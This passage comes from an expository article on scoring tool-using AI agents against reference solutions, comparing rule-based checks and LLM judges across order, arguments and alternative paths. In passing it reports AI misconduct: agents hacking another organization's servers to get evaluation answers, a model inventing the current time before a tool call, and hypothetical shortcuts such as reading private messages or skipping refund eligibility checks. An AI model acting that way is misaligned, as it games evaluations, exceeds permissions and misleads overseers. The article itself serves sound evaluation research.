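2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
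3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right text and phone number, after milestone 3.

A program compares the milestones with the turns of the agent's run and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns to get the highest average similarity without breaking the order in the graph, and that average is the score. If the agent first tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again, it can still get full marks, because the program can assign milestone 3 to the second attempt. Position-by-position scoring would penalize the failed attempt and every call it displaced.

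Lu and colleagues also define minefields, events that must not happen. A run that triggers one scores 0. In one task, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so it should not call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool anyway.

Suppose the four milestones for Ana's email have to follow the order in the dependency graph. Milestone matching then gives A a score of 1. B has the price in euros only after it sends the email, so the program can't match both the euro fare milestone and the email milestone in the required order. If an unmatched milestone counts as 0, B scores 0.75.

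Writing milestones by hand is slow. For *ToolSandbox*, one expert created the 1,032 scenarios and another played the agent to test the milestones. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. An agent pursues a goal with real tools, and the software records the successful runs. A language model turns each run into a list of effects that any solution should produce, and fixes the order of two effects only if one depends on the other. A program then scores the original run against its own list and discards the task if a required effect is missing, which removes about a quarter of the tasks.

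The same kind of program scores the candidates, allowing extra calls and any order that the graph permits. Annotators reviewed its verdicts on all 750 results from one model and agreed with 74% of them. When the program passed a run, they agreed about 95% of the time, so most of its mistakes were failing runs that should have passed. These figures don't measure the order constraints separately from the rest of the scoring, but they do show that a scorer can accept independent steps in any order without being lenient.

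### How an LLM judge can tell the two apart

An LLM judge has to infer the same dependencies without being given the graph. For each call, it has to determine whether the argument values came from the user's request, another call's result or neither, and check that any source came before the call. In A's run, the weather lookup uses a city and a date from the request, so it can go anywhere before the email. In B's run, the email gives a price before any call has returned one in euros. The judge also has to notice dependencies that don't appear in the arguments, such as the need to read a policy before acting on it.

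Verma and colleagues describe a real case much like candidate A. A user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The reference calculates how unusual the time is, then how unusual the amount is, then combines the two. The agent made the first two calls in the opposite order. The rule-based program gave it 0.33 for sequence, since only the last call was in the same position. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model acting as the judge, gave it 1, with the explanation that the agent calculated the individual deviations before combining them. Its verdict was the same without the reference.

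Judges can also treat dependent steps as independent. In another case from the same benchmark, a user asks whether a cloud-computing bill will exceed the budget. The agent makes two calls, and the first needs a predicted trend that the user hasn't supplied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing input when it judged without the reference, but with the reference in its prompt, it gave full marks for sequence and described the two calls as independent.

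Overall figures from this benchmark are harder to interpret. With the reference in the prompt, the judges' scores differed most from the program's on sequence, but QwQ-32B's sensible verdict on the purchase counts as one of those differences. The judge is told to check whether the order is logical and prerequisites come first, while the program checks whether each tool is in the same position as in the reference. A judge that follows its instructions well will therefore disagree with the program whenever an agent swaps two independent steps.

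The judges' accuracy also depended on the shape of the dependency graph. Verma and colleagues measured how close the judges' scores were to the program's, with 100% meaning identical, and averaged this over all four parts of correctness. With the reference, the six main judges reached 92% to 94% on tasks in which one step leads to several independent ones, but only 80% to 88% on tasks in which several results feed into one step, as in Ana's email. This may be because a judge can check independent branches one at a time but has to keep track of several at once when they come together.

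A study of surgical planning provides a more direct test, because its standard for correct order doesn't depend on matching positions. In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started from the protocol for a type of gastric bypass. Two experienced surgeons turned its requirements into rules about which steps each phase needs and which have to come before others. The researchers then assembled 191 valid sequences of steps, including variations on the standard order, and 199 invalid ones, which had order errors, steps that didn't belong in the phase, or both.

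Each LLM judge classified sequences as valid or invalid. For comparison, the researchers measured each sequence's similarity to the standard sequence using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Valid sequences accepted | Sequences with only order errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 11.3% |
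| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| Edit distance | 18.8% | 87.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly every sequence, whether the order was right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the order errors but also rejected 38% of the valid sequences. Edit distance marked most valid sequences as wrong, for the same reason that position matching penalizes candidate A. The judges were much better at detecting steps that didn't belong. GPT-5.2, for instance, rejected 97.1% of the sequences whose only errors were such steps.

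In one of the invalid sequences, the surgeon injects dye to test a new connection for leaks, but does so before clamping the bowel, so the dye could flow away and make the test useless. ChatGPT accepted the sequence on the grounds that it included all the required steps. A judge that applied the same reasoning to Ana's task would pass B, which also contains every required step.

But this is a harder test than judging B. The judges had descriptions of the phases and steps but not the surgeons' rules, because Li and colleagues didn't want to give away the answers. They also had no arguments or results to show which steps depended on which, so they had to rely on medical knowledge. All of these models have since been superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current judges would perform. The experiment is better evidence that a judge's ability to spot missing or unsuitable steps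 doesn't reliably predict its ability to spot steps in the wrong order.

A more specific question can produce much better results. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), the judge, Qwen3.8-Max, checked conversations for one kind of violation, in which the agent asks the user for information or permission and, in the same turn, makes a call that needs the answer. The judge had the agent's rules, the tool descriptions and the conversation up to that point. An independent human annotator reviewed 120 of the calls, including ambiguous ones, and agreed with the judge on 118.

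The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the question. But a judge that is asked about a particular dependency doesn't have to discover it. For Ana's task, the judge could be asked whether the agent had a euro price from a tool before it sent the email. If it only has to answer that question, it is less likely to accept the solution just because all four calls are present.

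*SIGIL* (2026), a paper on reliable agent execution, goes further and gives the judge a whole dependency graph. The judge, GPT-5, checks whether the agent met each requirement and respected each ordering constraint. If the agent breaks a constraint, it fails every requirement that the reference attaches to that constraint, though no requirement can fail twice.

B's score would then depend on how the author wrote the reference. Suppose each of the four calls is a requirement, and the requirements for the conversion and the email both include the condition that the conversion comes first. B fails two of the four requirements and scores 50%. If the author instead makes the order a fifth requirement, B fails only that one and scores 80%. A benchmark that passes a run only if it meets every requirement avoids this discrepancy, because B fails either way.

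## Different arguments

A candidate can make the same calls as the reference, in the same order, and still pass different values to the tools. E does this and is correct, while C does it and is wrong. There are four kinds of difference:

| Kind of difference | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The same value in another form | E: `date="3 May 2026"` | None, if the tool reads both forms |
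| A different value that works equally well | `destination="FCO"`, the code for Rome's Fiumicino airport | None, if the cheapest direct flight lands at Fiumicino |
| An extra argument that the tool accepts | D: `currency="EUR"` | The fare arrives in euros |
| A wrong value | C: `date="2026-05-04"` | The fare is for the wrong day |

Whether an extra argument is harmless depends on what the agent does next. Suppose an agent added `currency="EUR"` but, unlike D, still converted the result from kroner. It would turn 100.30 euros into about 8.53 and send Ana a fare that was far too low.

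Wrong values are also harder to notice than malformed calls. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tools that change over time, a language model sorts runs by their main error. Its instructions separate missing or misnamed arguments from well-formed calls with wrong values, such as wrong dates or swapped identities. A tool normally answers a malformed call with an error message, which the judge can see in the trajectory. But the flight search would accept 4 May as a valid date and return no error.

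### Comparing values by rule

A program can compare arguments by name alone, require identical values, or check each value against a list of acceptable ones. The table shows how these methods and an LLM judge treat the four flight searches.

| Flight search | Names only | Exact values | List of accepted values | LLM judge with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: date in another form | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts if the list has that form | Should accept |
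| `destination="FCO"` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts if the list has "FCO" | Can't tell from the call alone |
| D: extra `currency="EUR"` | Half credit | Rejects | Accepts if the list allows it | Should accept if the prompt describes the argument |
| C: wrong date | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Should reject, unless its instructions are to ignore values |

The half credit for D comes from the rule-based program in AgentJudgeBench, and human annotators often disagreed with it. Verma and colleagues found that the annotators accepted 99 of the program's 120 parameter scores (82.5%), but at least 92.5% of its scores for each of the other three parts of correctness. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had added an argument that the tool accepts but the reference doesn't contain, and the annotator considered the call correct. These cases make little difference to the benchmark as a whole,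 because extra arguments were the only fault in just 0.83% of all the agents' calls. They were more common in the human check because the researchers chose mostly imperfect solutions for it.

The researchers also told their LLM judges not to evaluate values. The agents in this benchmark plan all their calls before seeing any results, so later calls often contain placeholders instead of real values. The instruction is reasonable for such plans, but a judge that follows it will give C full marks. With the reference in the prompt, agreement between the six main judges' parameter scores and the program's ranged from 86.5% to 90%. These figures don't show whether the judges would have noticed a wrong date, because neither the judges nor the program checked for one.

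Requiring identical values catches C but also rejects the three harmless variations. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calls, is more flexible. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a comparison based on abstract syntax trees. A program breaks each call down into a tree containing the function's name and its arguments, so that spacing and other details of how the agent wrote the call don't matter. It then compares the values with the benchmark's answers, which can list several alternatives for one argument. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark, shows these answers in a separate folder named `possible_answer`. For Ana's flight search, a list of accepted values could look like this:

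```
origin        "Oslo", "OSL"
destination   "Rome", "ROM"
date          "2026-05-03", "3 May 2026", "May 3, 2026"
direct        True
currency      omitted, "NOK", "EUR"
```

This list accepts E's date and D's extra argument but rejects C's date. Checking against it requires no model and gives the same verdict every time. For this reason, *Notation Matters* (2026), which used the current version, BFCL V4, calls BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks. V4 also tests web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

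But someone has to list every acceptable value in advance, which is manageable for a date and impossible for the text of Ana's email.

Lists of alternatives also cause errors when the correct value is itself a list. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should handle a request, found that BFCL's checker always treats the outermost list in a reference answer as a set of alternatives. If an argument should be a table with three rows, the checker accepts only a single row and fails an agent that supplies all three. In another case, the checker crashed on a nested argument and marked the whole entry wrong, regardless of what the agent had written.

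Some programs check values against the user's request instead of a reference. *RGFC* (2026) counts a value as an exact match if the request contains the same number or, ignoring capitalization, the same text. This can expose values that the agent made up. But the check couldn't distinguish the reference from C, because the request has "3 May" rather than "2026-05-03", so even the reference's date wouldn't match.

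### Judging values by meaning

*PluginEval* (2026) has an LLM judge compare arguments by meaning. The judge receives the candidate's calls, human-verified reference calls, and the user's request. It may use the request only to decide whether two values are equivalent. It may not add requirements or accept a call just because it looks plausible.

These instructions should lead the judge to accept E's date and reject C's. They are less helpful with "FCO", which doesn't mean the same as "Rome" but may produce the same fare. *UniACE* (2026) gives its judge less freedom by telling it to apply BFCL V4's rules. The function name must match strictly, but a number can count as equal to the same number written as text.

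No instruction can settle the case of "FCO", because the answer depends on the environment. Rome has two main airports, Fiumicino and Ciampino. Suppose a search for "Rome" covers both and a search for "FCO" covers only Fiumicino. If the cheapest direct flight lands at Fiumicino, both searches return 1180 kroner and Ana gets the right fare. If it lands at Ciampino, the search for "FCO" misses it and Ana gets a fare that is too high. The two calls look the same in both situations, so a judge can't tell the situations apart, however much it knows about Rome's airports.

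The judge could tell these cases apart if the prompt included the results of both searches, or if it had tools to run the reference's search itself. With a fixed copy of the flight data, the benchmark's makers could also run both searches in advance and add "FCO" to the accepted values if the fares matched. They would still have to decide whether to pass an agent that finds the right fare with a search that was too narrow. They should pass it if the benchmark measures outcomes, but could reasonably fail it if the benchmark measures whether the agent works reliably.

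Whether two arguments differ only in form can depend on the tool. The date "03/05/2026" is 3 May to a tool that reads the day first and 5 March to one that reads the month first. If the tool description doesn't specify the format, the judge has to check the search results to see which date the tool used.

### How well judges recognize equivalent answers

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how accurately judges compare final answers with a reference. They collected 1,000 questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct solution and one wrong solution. At least two people labeled every solution. The set has equal numbers of questions for four types of answer, and guessing would be right half the time. These are some of the results:

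| Judge | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% |

The program came close to Llama on numbers and expressions but did little better than guessing on text. The judges typically erred by rejecting correct answers in an unfamiliar form, often because an answer gave several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.1% on answers with several numbers and 78.1% on equations. Without the reference, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, another strong judge in this test, dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%.

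Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 solutions on which five models had split three to two. GPT-4o judged 72.6% of these correctly and gpt-oss-120b 87.9%. Only 291 of the solutions are correct, so GPT-4o scored only 1.7 points above the 70.9% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. The researchers attribute the small share of correct solutions to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. Strong judges therefore make both false passes and false fails on difficult comparisons.

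These were answers to reasoning questions, though. Judging a tool's arguments also requires knowing which values the tool accepts and where the agent got the value it used.

### How well judges catch wrong arguments

Researchers can test whether judges catch wrong arguments by inserting them into correct calls. *BabelJudge* includes a way to do this but reports no results for it. In Mohammadi's refund tests, 50 runs contained an invented product code. A judge with 14 billion parameters, told to check every step, flagged all 50 and none of the 100 correct runs. But the judge could see in the trajectory that looking up the invented code had failed. C is probably harder to catch because its search returns an ordinary fare.

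*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on arguments more broadly. The seven judges were five open-weight language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and two models designed to return only a score. Each judge saw one argument at a time, along with the conversation, recent calls and the tool's description, but at first no reference. It then estimated the probability that the argument's value was correct.

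One of the three benchmarks, FinTrace, has 2,334 correct calls for financial queries and an equal number of altered copies, each with one argument changed by a fixed rule. Ma and colleagues ran four of the judges on 500 of its arguments. None accepted more than 11.4% of the altered values.

The judges also rejected many correct values, especially defaults, which the tool's description specifies and the user may never mention. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. On a benchmark of single requests, the judges then accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. The defaults were no less reliable, since 77% of them were correct, compared with 75% of the values in the conversation. In Ana's task, `source="NOK"` could cause a similar false fail, because the request never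 mentions kroner and a judge might not see the search results.

Shortening the trajectory made judges much less accurate. For 257 test cases, Ma and colleagues moved the correct value into an earlier tool result, where it appeared among seven wrong values. They then measured how often a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. Four judges did this 92% to 99.9% of the time when the correct value was visible, but only 40% to 49% of the time when the software cut off the result before the correct value and left a wrong one visible. Three of the judges recovered to at least 98% when they received the full history. Developers who trim long results to save space can therefore cause both false passes and false fails.

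Giving the judges a reference improved all four of them on all three benchmarks. To produce the reference, a separate model read the whole history, without seeing the value under test, and wrote down which value it expected and why. On tasks with many steps and long tool results, Qwen3.8-27B, the largest judge, scored the correct value higher 95.1% of the time with the reference, up from 78.9% without it.

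To test how much the judges relied on this reference, the researchers replaced its correct value with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models' mistakes, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. On FinTrace, whose wrong values were made by rule, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points. This suggests that errors made by rule are easier to recognize than real ones, so tests with artificially damaged arguments may make judges look better than they are.

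The percentages probably understate what the strongest current models can do, since Ma and colleagues tested no language model larger than 27 billion parameters. The labels are also imperfect. Two annotators checked 100 items each from FinTrace and the multi-step benchmark and couldn't confirm 4% and 3% of them, respectively. Each argument has only one value marked as correct, and the researchers warn that a reference naming that value can lead a judge to reject another valid one. A reference that helps the judge catch C's date could also lead it to fail an agent that searched for "FCO" and found the right fare.

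## Alternative paths

Candidate D sends Ana the right email without following the reference. Its agent asked the flight search for a price in euros, so it didn't need to call the currency converter. A judge that checks the reference's calls one by one will find one missing call and one extra argument, but neither difference shows whether D did what the user asked.

A wrong solution can look closer to the reference than a correct one. Suppose candidate F made the same three calls as D but left out the `currency` argument, and so emailed Ana a fare of 1180 kroner instead of a fare in euros. The rule-based program in AgentJudgeBench would give F an average of 0.75, higher than D's 0.71, because F has no extra argument.

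To tell D from F, the judge has to start from the user's request and check that earlier calls supplied everything the email needs. The flight search supplied the price in euros in D, but nothing did in F. The reference still helps, because its conversion step shows that the flight search normally returns kroner. But the judge is then using the reference as information about the task rather than as a list of required steps.

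### Asking whether a plan would work

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this approach in its judge's instructions. In 1,109 of the benchmark's 4,209 test cases, an agent receives a request and a set of tools and must write out its whole plan, including every tool call, before it sees any results. Nobody runs the plan, so the judge has no end state to check and must judge from the text whether the plan would succeed.

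The reference plans for these cases average about 12 steps. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each case, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers describe each reference plan as one validated solution, not necessarily the only or best one.

The judge is prompted to check for "solvability", not "similarity". The expert's plan is one valid way to solve the problem, and the agent doesn't have to match it. The judge looks separately for six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving out part of the task, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing tools or facts. A different path counts as faulty logic only if it has a real defect, such as a missing prerequisite or a step that uses a result the agent doesn't have yet. Under these rules, D has no errors, while F leaves out part of the task.

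When a plan's calls are fundamentally unlike the expert's, the prompt also instructs the judge to analyze critically why they differ. That is sensible, but unusual plans then get closer inspection than familiar ones, which could produce extra false fails.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave each tool a cost and asked agents to find the lowest-cost plan. Some of the added tools could each replace several others at a lower total cost. The judge's instructions therefore had to say more explicitly that a valid plan must get full marks if it costs less than the expert's or is shorter or more direct. Plan D is an example because it uses an option of the flight search to save a call.

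### How much the reference helped

To test the judge, Sun and colleagues labeled 720 plans as correct or wrong and compared their labels with the verdicts of several models. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge they chose for the benchmark, matched their labels on 92.2% of the plans when it had the reference and on 80.8% when it didn't.

The paper also gives precision and recall, which make it possible to work out how many errors of each kind the judge made. With the reference, it disagreed with the human labels on 56 plans, with a precision of 90.11% and a recall of 97.09%. If T is the number of correct plans that it passed, then:

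false passes = T / 0.9011 − T ≈ 0.110 T

false fails = T / 0.9709 − T ≈ 0.030 T

False passes and false fails together come to about 0.140 T, where T is the number of correct plans the judge passed. This total has to equal 56, so T is about 400. The whole numbers that fit the published percentages are 401 correct plans passed, 44 false passes and 12 false fails. The same calculation works for the judge without the reference.

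| | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans passed | 401 | 371 |
| Wrong plans passed (false passes) | 44 | 96 |
| Correct plans failed (false fails) | 12 | 42 |
| Wrong plans failed | 263 | 211 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Giving the judge the reference solution reduced both kinds of error. The judge passed 14% of the wrong plans instead of 31%, and failed 3% of the correct ones instead of 10%. The drop in false fails is more surprising, because a judge that accepted only the reference's path should have failed more correct plans when given the reference. But this effect could be missing from the overall figure if most of the correct plans followed the reference anyway.

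### Correct plans that differ from the reference

For this reason, the researchers also recorded which correct plans followed the reference (213) and which took a different path (54). The table shows how three judges treated both groups, with each judge's number of false passes for comparison. The false passes for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are again calculated from their precision and recall.

| Judge | Different but correct plans accepted | Correct plans like the reference accepted | Wrong plans accepted |
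|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 of 54 (92.6%) | 209 of 213 (98.1%) | 44 of 307 (14%) |
| GPT-5 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 192 of 213 (90.1%) | 28 of 307 (9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 of 54 (94.4%) | 204 of 213 (95.8%) | 114 of 307 (37%) |

All three judges accepted most of the 54 alternative plans, but the sample is small. Gemini accepted 92.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of about 82% to 97%, so it could wrongly fail as few as 3% or as many as 18% of such plans.

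Gemini failed 7.4% of the alternative plans and 1.9% of the familiar ones. It may penalize plans that differ from the reference, but the gap is based on eight errors in total. Claude showed almost no difference between the groups, and GPT-5 did better on the alternative plans.

A judge that passed everything would accept all 54 alternative plans, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good. Claude may have accepted some alternative plans only because it is lenient, since it also passed more than a third of the wrong plans. GPT-5 accepted the most alternative plans and the fewest wrong ones, which is the best evidence that a judge can accept other paths and still be strict.

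However, the two groups contain only 267 of the 413 correct plans. The other 146, which Sun and colleagues assign to neither group, account for 31 of GPT-5's 54 false fails and 28 of Claude's 40. If many of them also took a different path, both judges are less tolerant than the table suggests. The study has no reference-free results for the 54 plans, so it can't show whether the reference made the judges more or less likely to accept them. It also doesn't separate wrong plans that resemble the reference, like F, from those that don't.

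A plan can also satisfy a judge but fail when an agent carries it out. Sun and colleagues studied this with three agents on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. Gemini 3 Pro compared each agent's plan with hidden reference information and described the plan's faults without revealing the solution. The agent then revised the plan once and carried it out.

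On τ²-bench, the share of plans that the judge marked correct rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the agents' average task reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07, from a range of 0.56 to 0.62 with the original plans. The judge's criticisms did identify real faults, since all three agents improved on both benchmarks. Approval may have risen much more than results because the agents had revised their plans to answer the same judge's objections.

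### Subgoals

A judge can also avoid favoring one path by checking a list of subgoals. *OSWorld-Pro* has such lists for 305 computer tasks, with an average of 9.2 subgoals each. A language model wrote the subgoals, and human annotators corrected them. In one example, an agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change the slide's title, and save the file under a new name. The agent can use a menu, a button or a keyboard shortcut for any of these steps, and the judge only needs to check whether each step was done.

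The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, came close to human accuracy in judging which subgoals the agent completed, but not in everything else. The first four rows of the table use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers. The human figures come from reviewers who labeled the same runs independently.

| What the judge had to decide | GPT-5.6-Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
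| Which subgoal a step aims at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether that subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Share of subgoals given the right final status | 94.1% | 95.6% |

A per-subgoal accuracy of 94.1% is good, considering that the agents completed about 65% of the subgoals and a judge that always answered "completed" would be right that often. But an agent's main score is the share of tasks in which it completes every feasible subgoal, so one error can change a task's result. If the judge's errors were independent, the judge would score every subgoal correctly in only about 57% of tasks with around nine subgoals. The same calculation gives 66% for the human reviewers. The real figures are probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in difficult runs.

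The low feasibility score matters especially for alternative paths. To decide that a subgoal is impossible, the judge has to rule out every way of reaching it, including those the agent never tried. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. GPT-5.6-Sol answered "infeasible" 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people. More reasoning lowered its feasibility score, from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 with the maximum.

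The subgoals also restrict the order in which the agent can work. *OSWorld-Pro* includes only tasks whose subgoals depend on one another in sequence, and the judge's prompt doesn't allow a step to count toward an earlier subgoal once the agent has moved on. That suits the presentation task, where the agent can't change a slide's title before adding the slide, but it wouldn't suit Ana's. If the list put the forecast before the fare, candidate A would reach the second subgoal first and then have to go back to the first.

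D would cause a different problem because its flight search finds the fare and gets it in euros in a single step. The judge's prompt allows it to assign one step to several subgoals, but only sparingly, because such steps are rare (less than 2% of steps in the human-labeled runs). That share could be much larger for an agent that writes a program to do several things at once. A benchmark that uses subgoals for tool calls would therefore need to drop the fixed sequence and count one call toward every subgoal it satisfies.

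### Plans with more or fewer steps

Two plans can also describe the same path in different detail. One person might write "add the highest-rated activity to the wish list", and an agent might split this into finding the activity, opening its page and clicking a button. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared plans in a way that allows for this. Their judge, GPT-5-nano, received a human plan and an agent's plan for the same task and classified the steps of both with two decision trees:

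```
Each step of the human plan:
  one agent step does the same thing      -> perfect match
  an agent step does only part of it      -> partial match
  several agent steps do it together      -> decomposed
  none of these                           -> missing

Each step of the agent's plan:
  corresponds to some human step          -> matched
  corresponds to none                     -> unmatched
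```

One study compared human and agent plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The human plans averaged about 3 steps, and the agent's plans averaged 5.5 when it wrote them in ordinary language. The agent matched 60.6% of the human steps perfectly, split another 29.5% into smaller steps, and left out 4.2%. A judge that counted only perfect matches would have mistaken most of this extra detail for missing steps and might have rated the plans as poor.

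The trees work less well when the agent combines steps, because they have no label for two human steps that become one agent step. The judge could easily label D's currency conversion as missing, which is the same label it would give F's, where the conversion really is missing. Fallback steps have a similar problem. In one example, the agent planned to search again if it couldn't find a suitable video game guide, and the judge labeled this precaution as unmatched because the human plan had nothing like it.

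A plan can also work better after becoming less similar to the human one. Aghzal and colleagues let the agent revise its plan once after exploring the website. Perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of the agent's steps that corresponded to any human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. Yet the agent completed more subgoals and tasks with the revised plans. The human plans came from annotations made in advance, while the agent was reacting to what it had found on the live site.

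The researchers checked some of their other LLM judgements by hand and agreed with 41 of 50 verdicts on whether the agent had achieved a subgoal and 43 of 50 on whether it had completed the task. They report no such check for the alignment labels, so some of the differences between plans may be the judge's mistakes. Even if the labels are accurate, they are better suited to describing how two plans differ than to deciding whether the agent's plan is correct.

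### End states and forbidden shortcuts

An end-state check ignores the path most completely. If the benchmark checks only the email to Ana, D passes and F fails, and nobody has to decide how the two relate to the reference.

The drawback of checking only the final result is that bad paths can pass too, and not only lucky guesses. An agent could copy the fare from a private message it had no permission to read. At Mohammadi's refund desk, an agent could issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. If the customer was eligible, the database would look the same as after a proper check, but the agent might next refund someone who wasn't.

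*OSWorld-Pro* describes this as a growing problem, because stronger agents are better at finding undesirable ways to reach the right outcome. It cites a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked another organization's servers to get the answers to an evaluation. An end-state check can't detect this, since the agents submit correct answers.

One remedy is to add a list of forbidden events to the end state, like the minefields in ToolSandbox. A program can then fail any run that reads a private message, or that issues a refund before checking eligibility. But someone has to anticipate each shortcut, just as reference writers have to anticipate valid alternatives. An LLM judge given the full trajectory and a statement of what the agent is allowed to do could also catch shortcuts that aren't on the list, though it could easily overlook a guessed fare when the number is right.

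An agent scored only on its end state also gets zero whether it fails at its first subgoal or its ninth. The end state doesn't show wasted effort in successful runs either. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Whether such a run should score lower depends on whether the benchmark measures efficiency as well as success.

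### Proofs that use a different argument

Mathematics has the same problem in a purer form, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have no steps in common. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, built a grader for solutions to olympiad problems that first looks for a reference with the same approach. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then works in five steps:

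1. It groups the reference solutions by their main ideas.
2. It finds the group closest to the candidate's proof.
3. It breaks a reference from that group into main steps and smaller ones.
4. It divides seven points among the main steps.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate's proof and awards points for the steps that are right.

The second step matters most for alternative paths. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a model that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to tell how far someone else has got with another approach. A reference doesn't help much if its approach differs from that of the solution being scored. For Ana's task, the equivalent would be to store both the four-call and the three-call solutions, and to show the judge only the three-call one when it scores D. Showing a single reference avoids the confusion that several in one prompt can cause.

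The researchers tested the grader on 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, and on twelve models' solutions to olympiad problems from 2025. The table shows how far the grades were from human grades on average, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Grading method | Error, 2025 problems | Error, shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
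| Closest reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference and a points scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The closest reference solution made only a small difference until the grader also used it to draw up a points scheme. In the last row, a candidate solution earns points for proving the same intermediate results as the reference, or equivalent ones, so its proofs of them can differ somewhat. Averaging several grades from the reference-free method didn't produce similar gains, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

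Most of the benefit was in partial credit. Without a reference, the grader almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. But every method, including the one with no reference, separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well. A benchmark that only grades pass or fail would therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

The experiment doesn't include separate results for correct proofs that resemble none of the references, and the method has two weaknesses in handling them. The grader has to choose one of the groups, even if none fits. In the fifth step, it also treats any contradiction with the chosen reference as an error in the candidate's proof. This works if the reference is correct, because two valid proofs can't contradict each other about the same facts. But the references may be incomplete or wrong, because the prompt that selects forum posts accepts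 such attempts.

For tool calls, the rule would be risky even with a perfect reference. The reference's flight search returns 1180 and D's returns 100.30 for the same flight, which is the same price in different currencies. A judge that looked for contradictions could mark D's fare as wrong.

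## What seeing the reference does to the verdict

A reference can mislead a judge as well as help it. Researchers measure the overall effect by having a judge score the same solutions with and without the reference in the prompt. They also give judges false references to test whether a judge checks what it reads or is prone to anchoring, which means shifting its verdict toward information in the prompt whether or not that information is correct.

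### The same plans, with and without a reference

Verma and colleagues made this comparison for tool calls. Their 3,808 tasks come from 15 areas of business, such as contract management and energy grids. Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard version of the user's request. The harder versions are vaguer about names, numbers and the tools needed, but the reference stays the same. Three language models checked 198 of the tasks. All three judged the hard request harder than the medium one in 94% of cases, but the medium one harder than the easy one in only 58%.

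Five agents planned the calls, from the small SmolLM3-3B to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Six judges then scored every plan for its tools, arguments, sequence and coverage, with and without the reference, which produced 321,648 pairs of evaluations. The standard was the rule-based program that compares each plan with the reference. Verma and colleagues call a judge's closeness to the program its alignment:

alignment = average of (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

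For example, the program scores candidate A at 0.5 for sequence, so a judge that gives A full marks has 50% alignment on that part.

Alignment fell as requests got harder for every combination of agent and judge. With the reference, average alignment fell from 88.9% on easy requests to 80.9% on hard ones. Without it, the average fell from 90.5% to 78.6%, a drop about 1.5 times as large. On hard requests without the reference, the six judges' averages were all between 77.9% and 79.7%, although the models differed greatly in size. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling set mainly by task difficulty.

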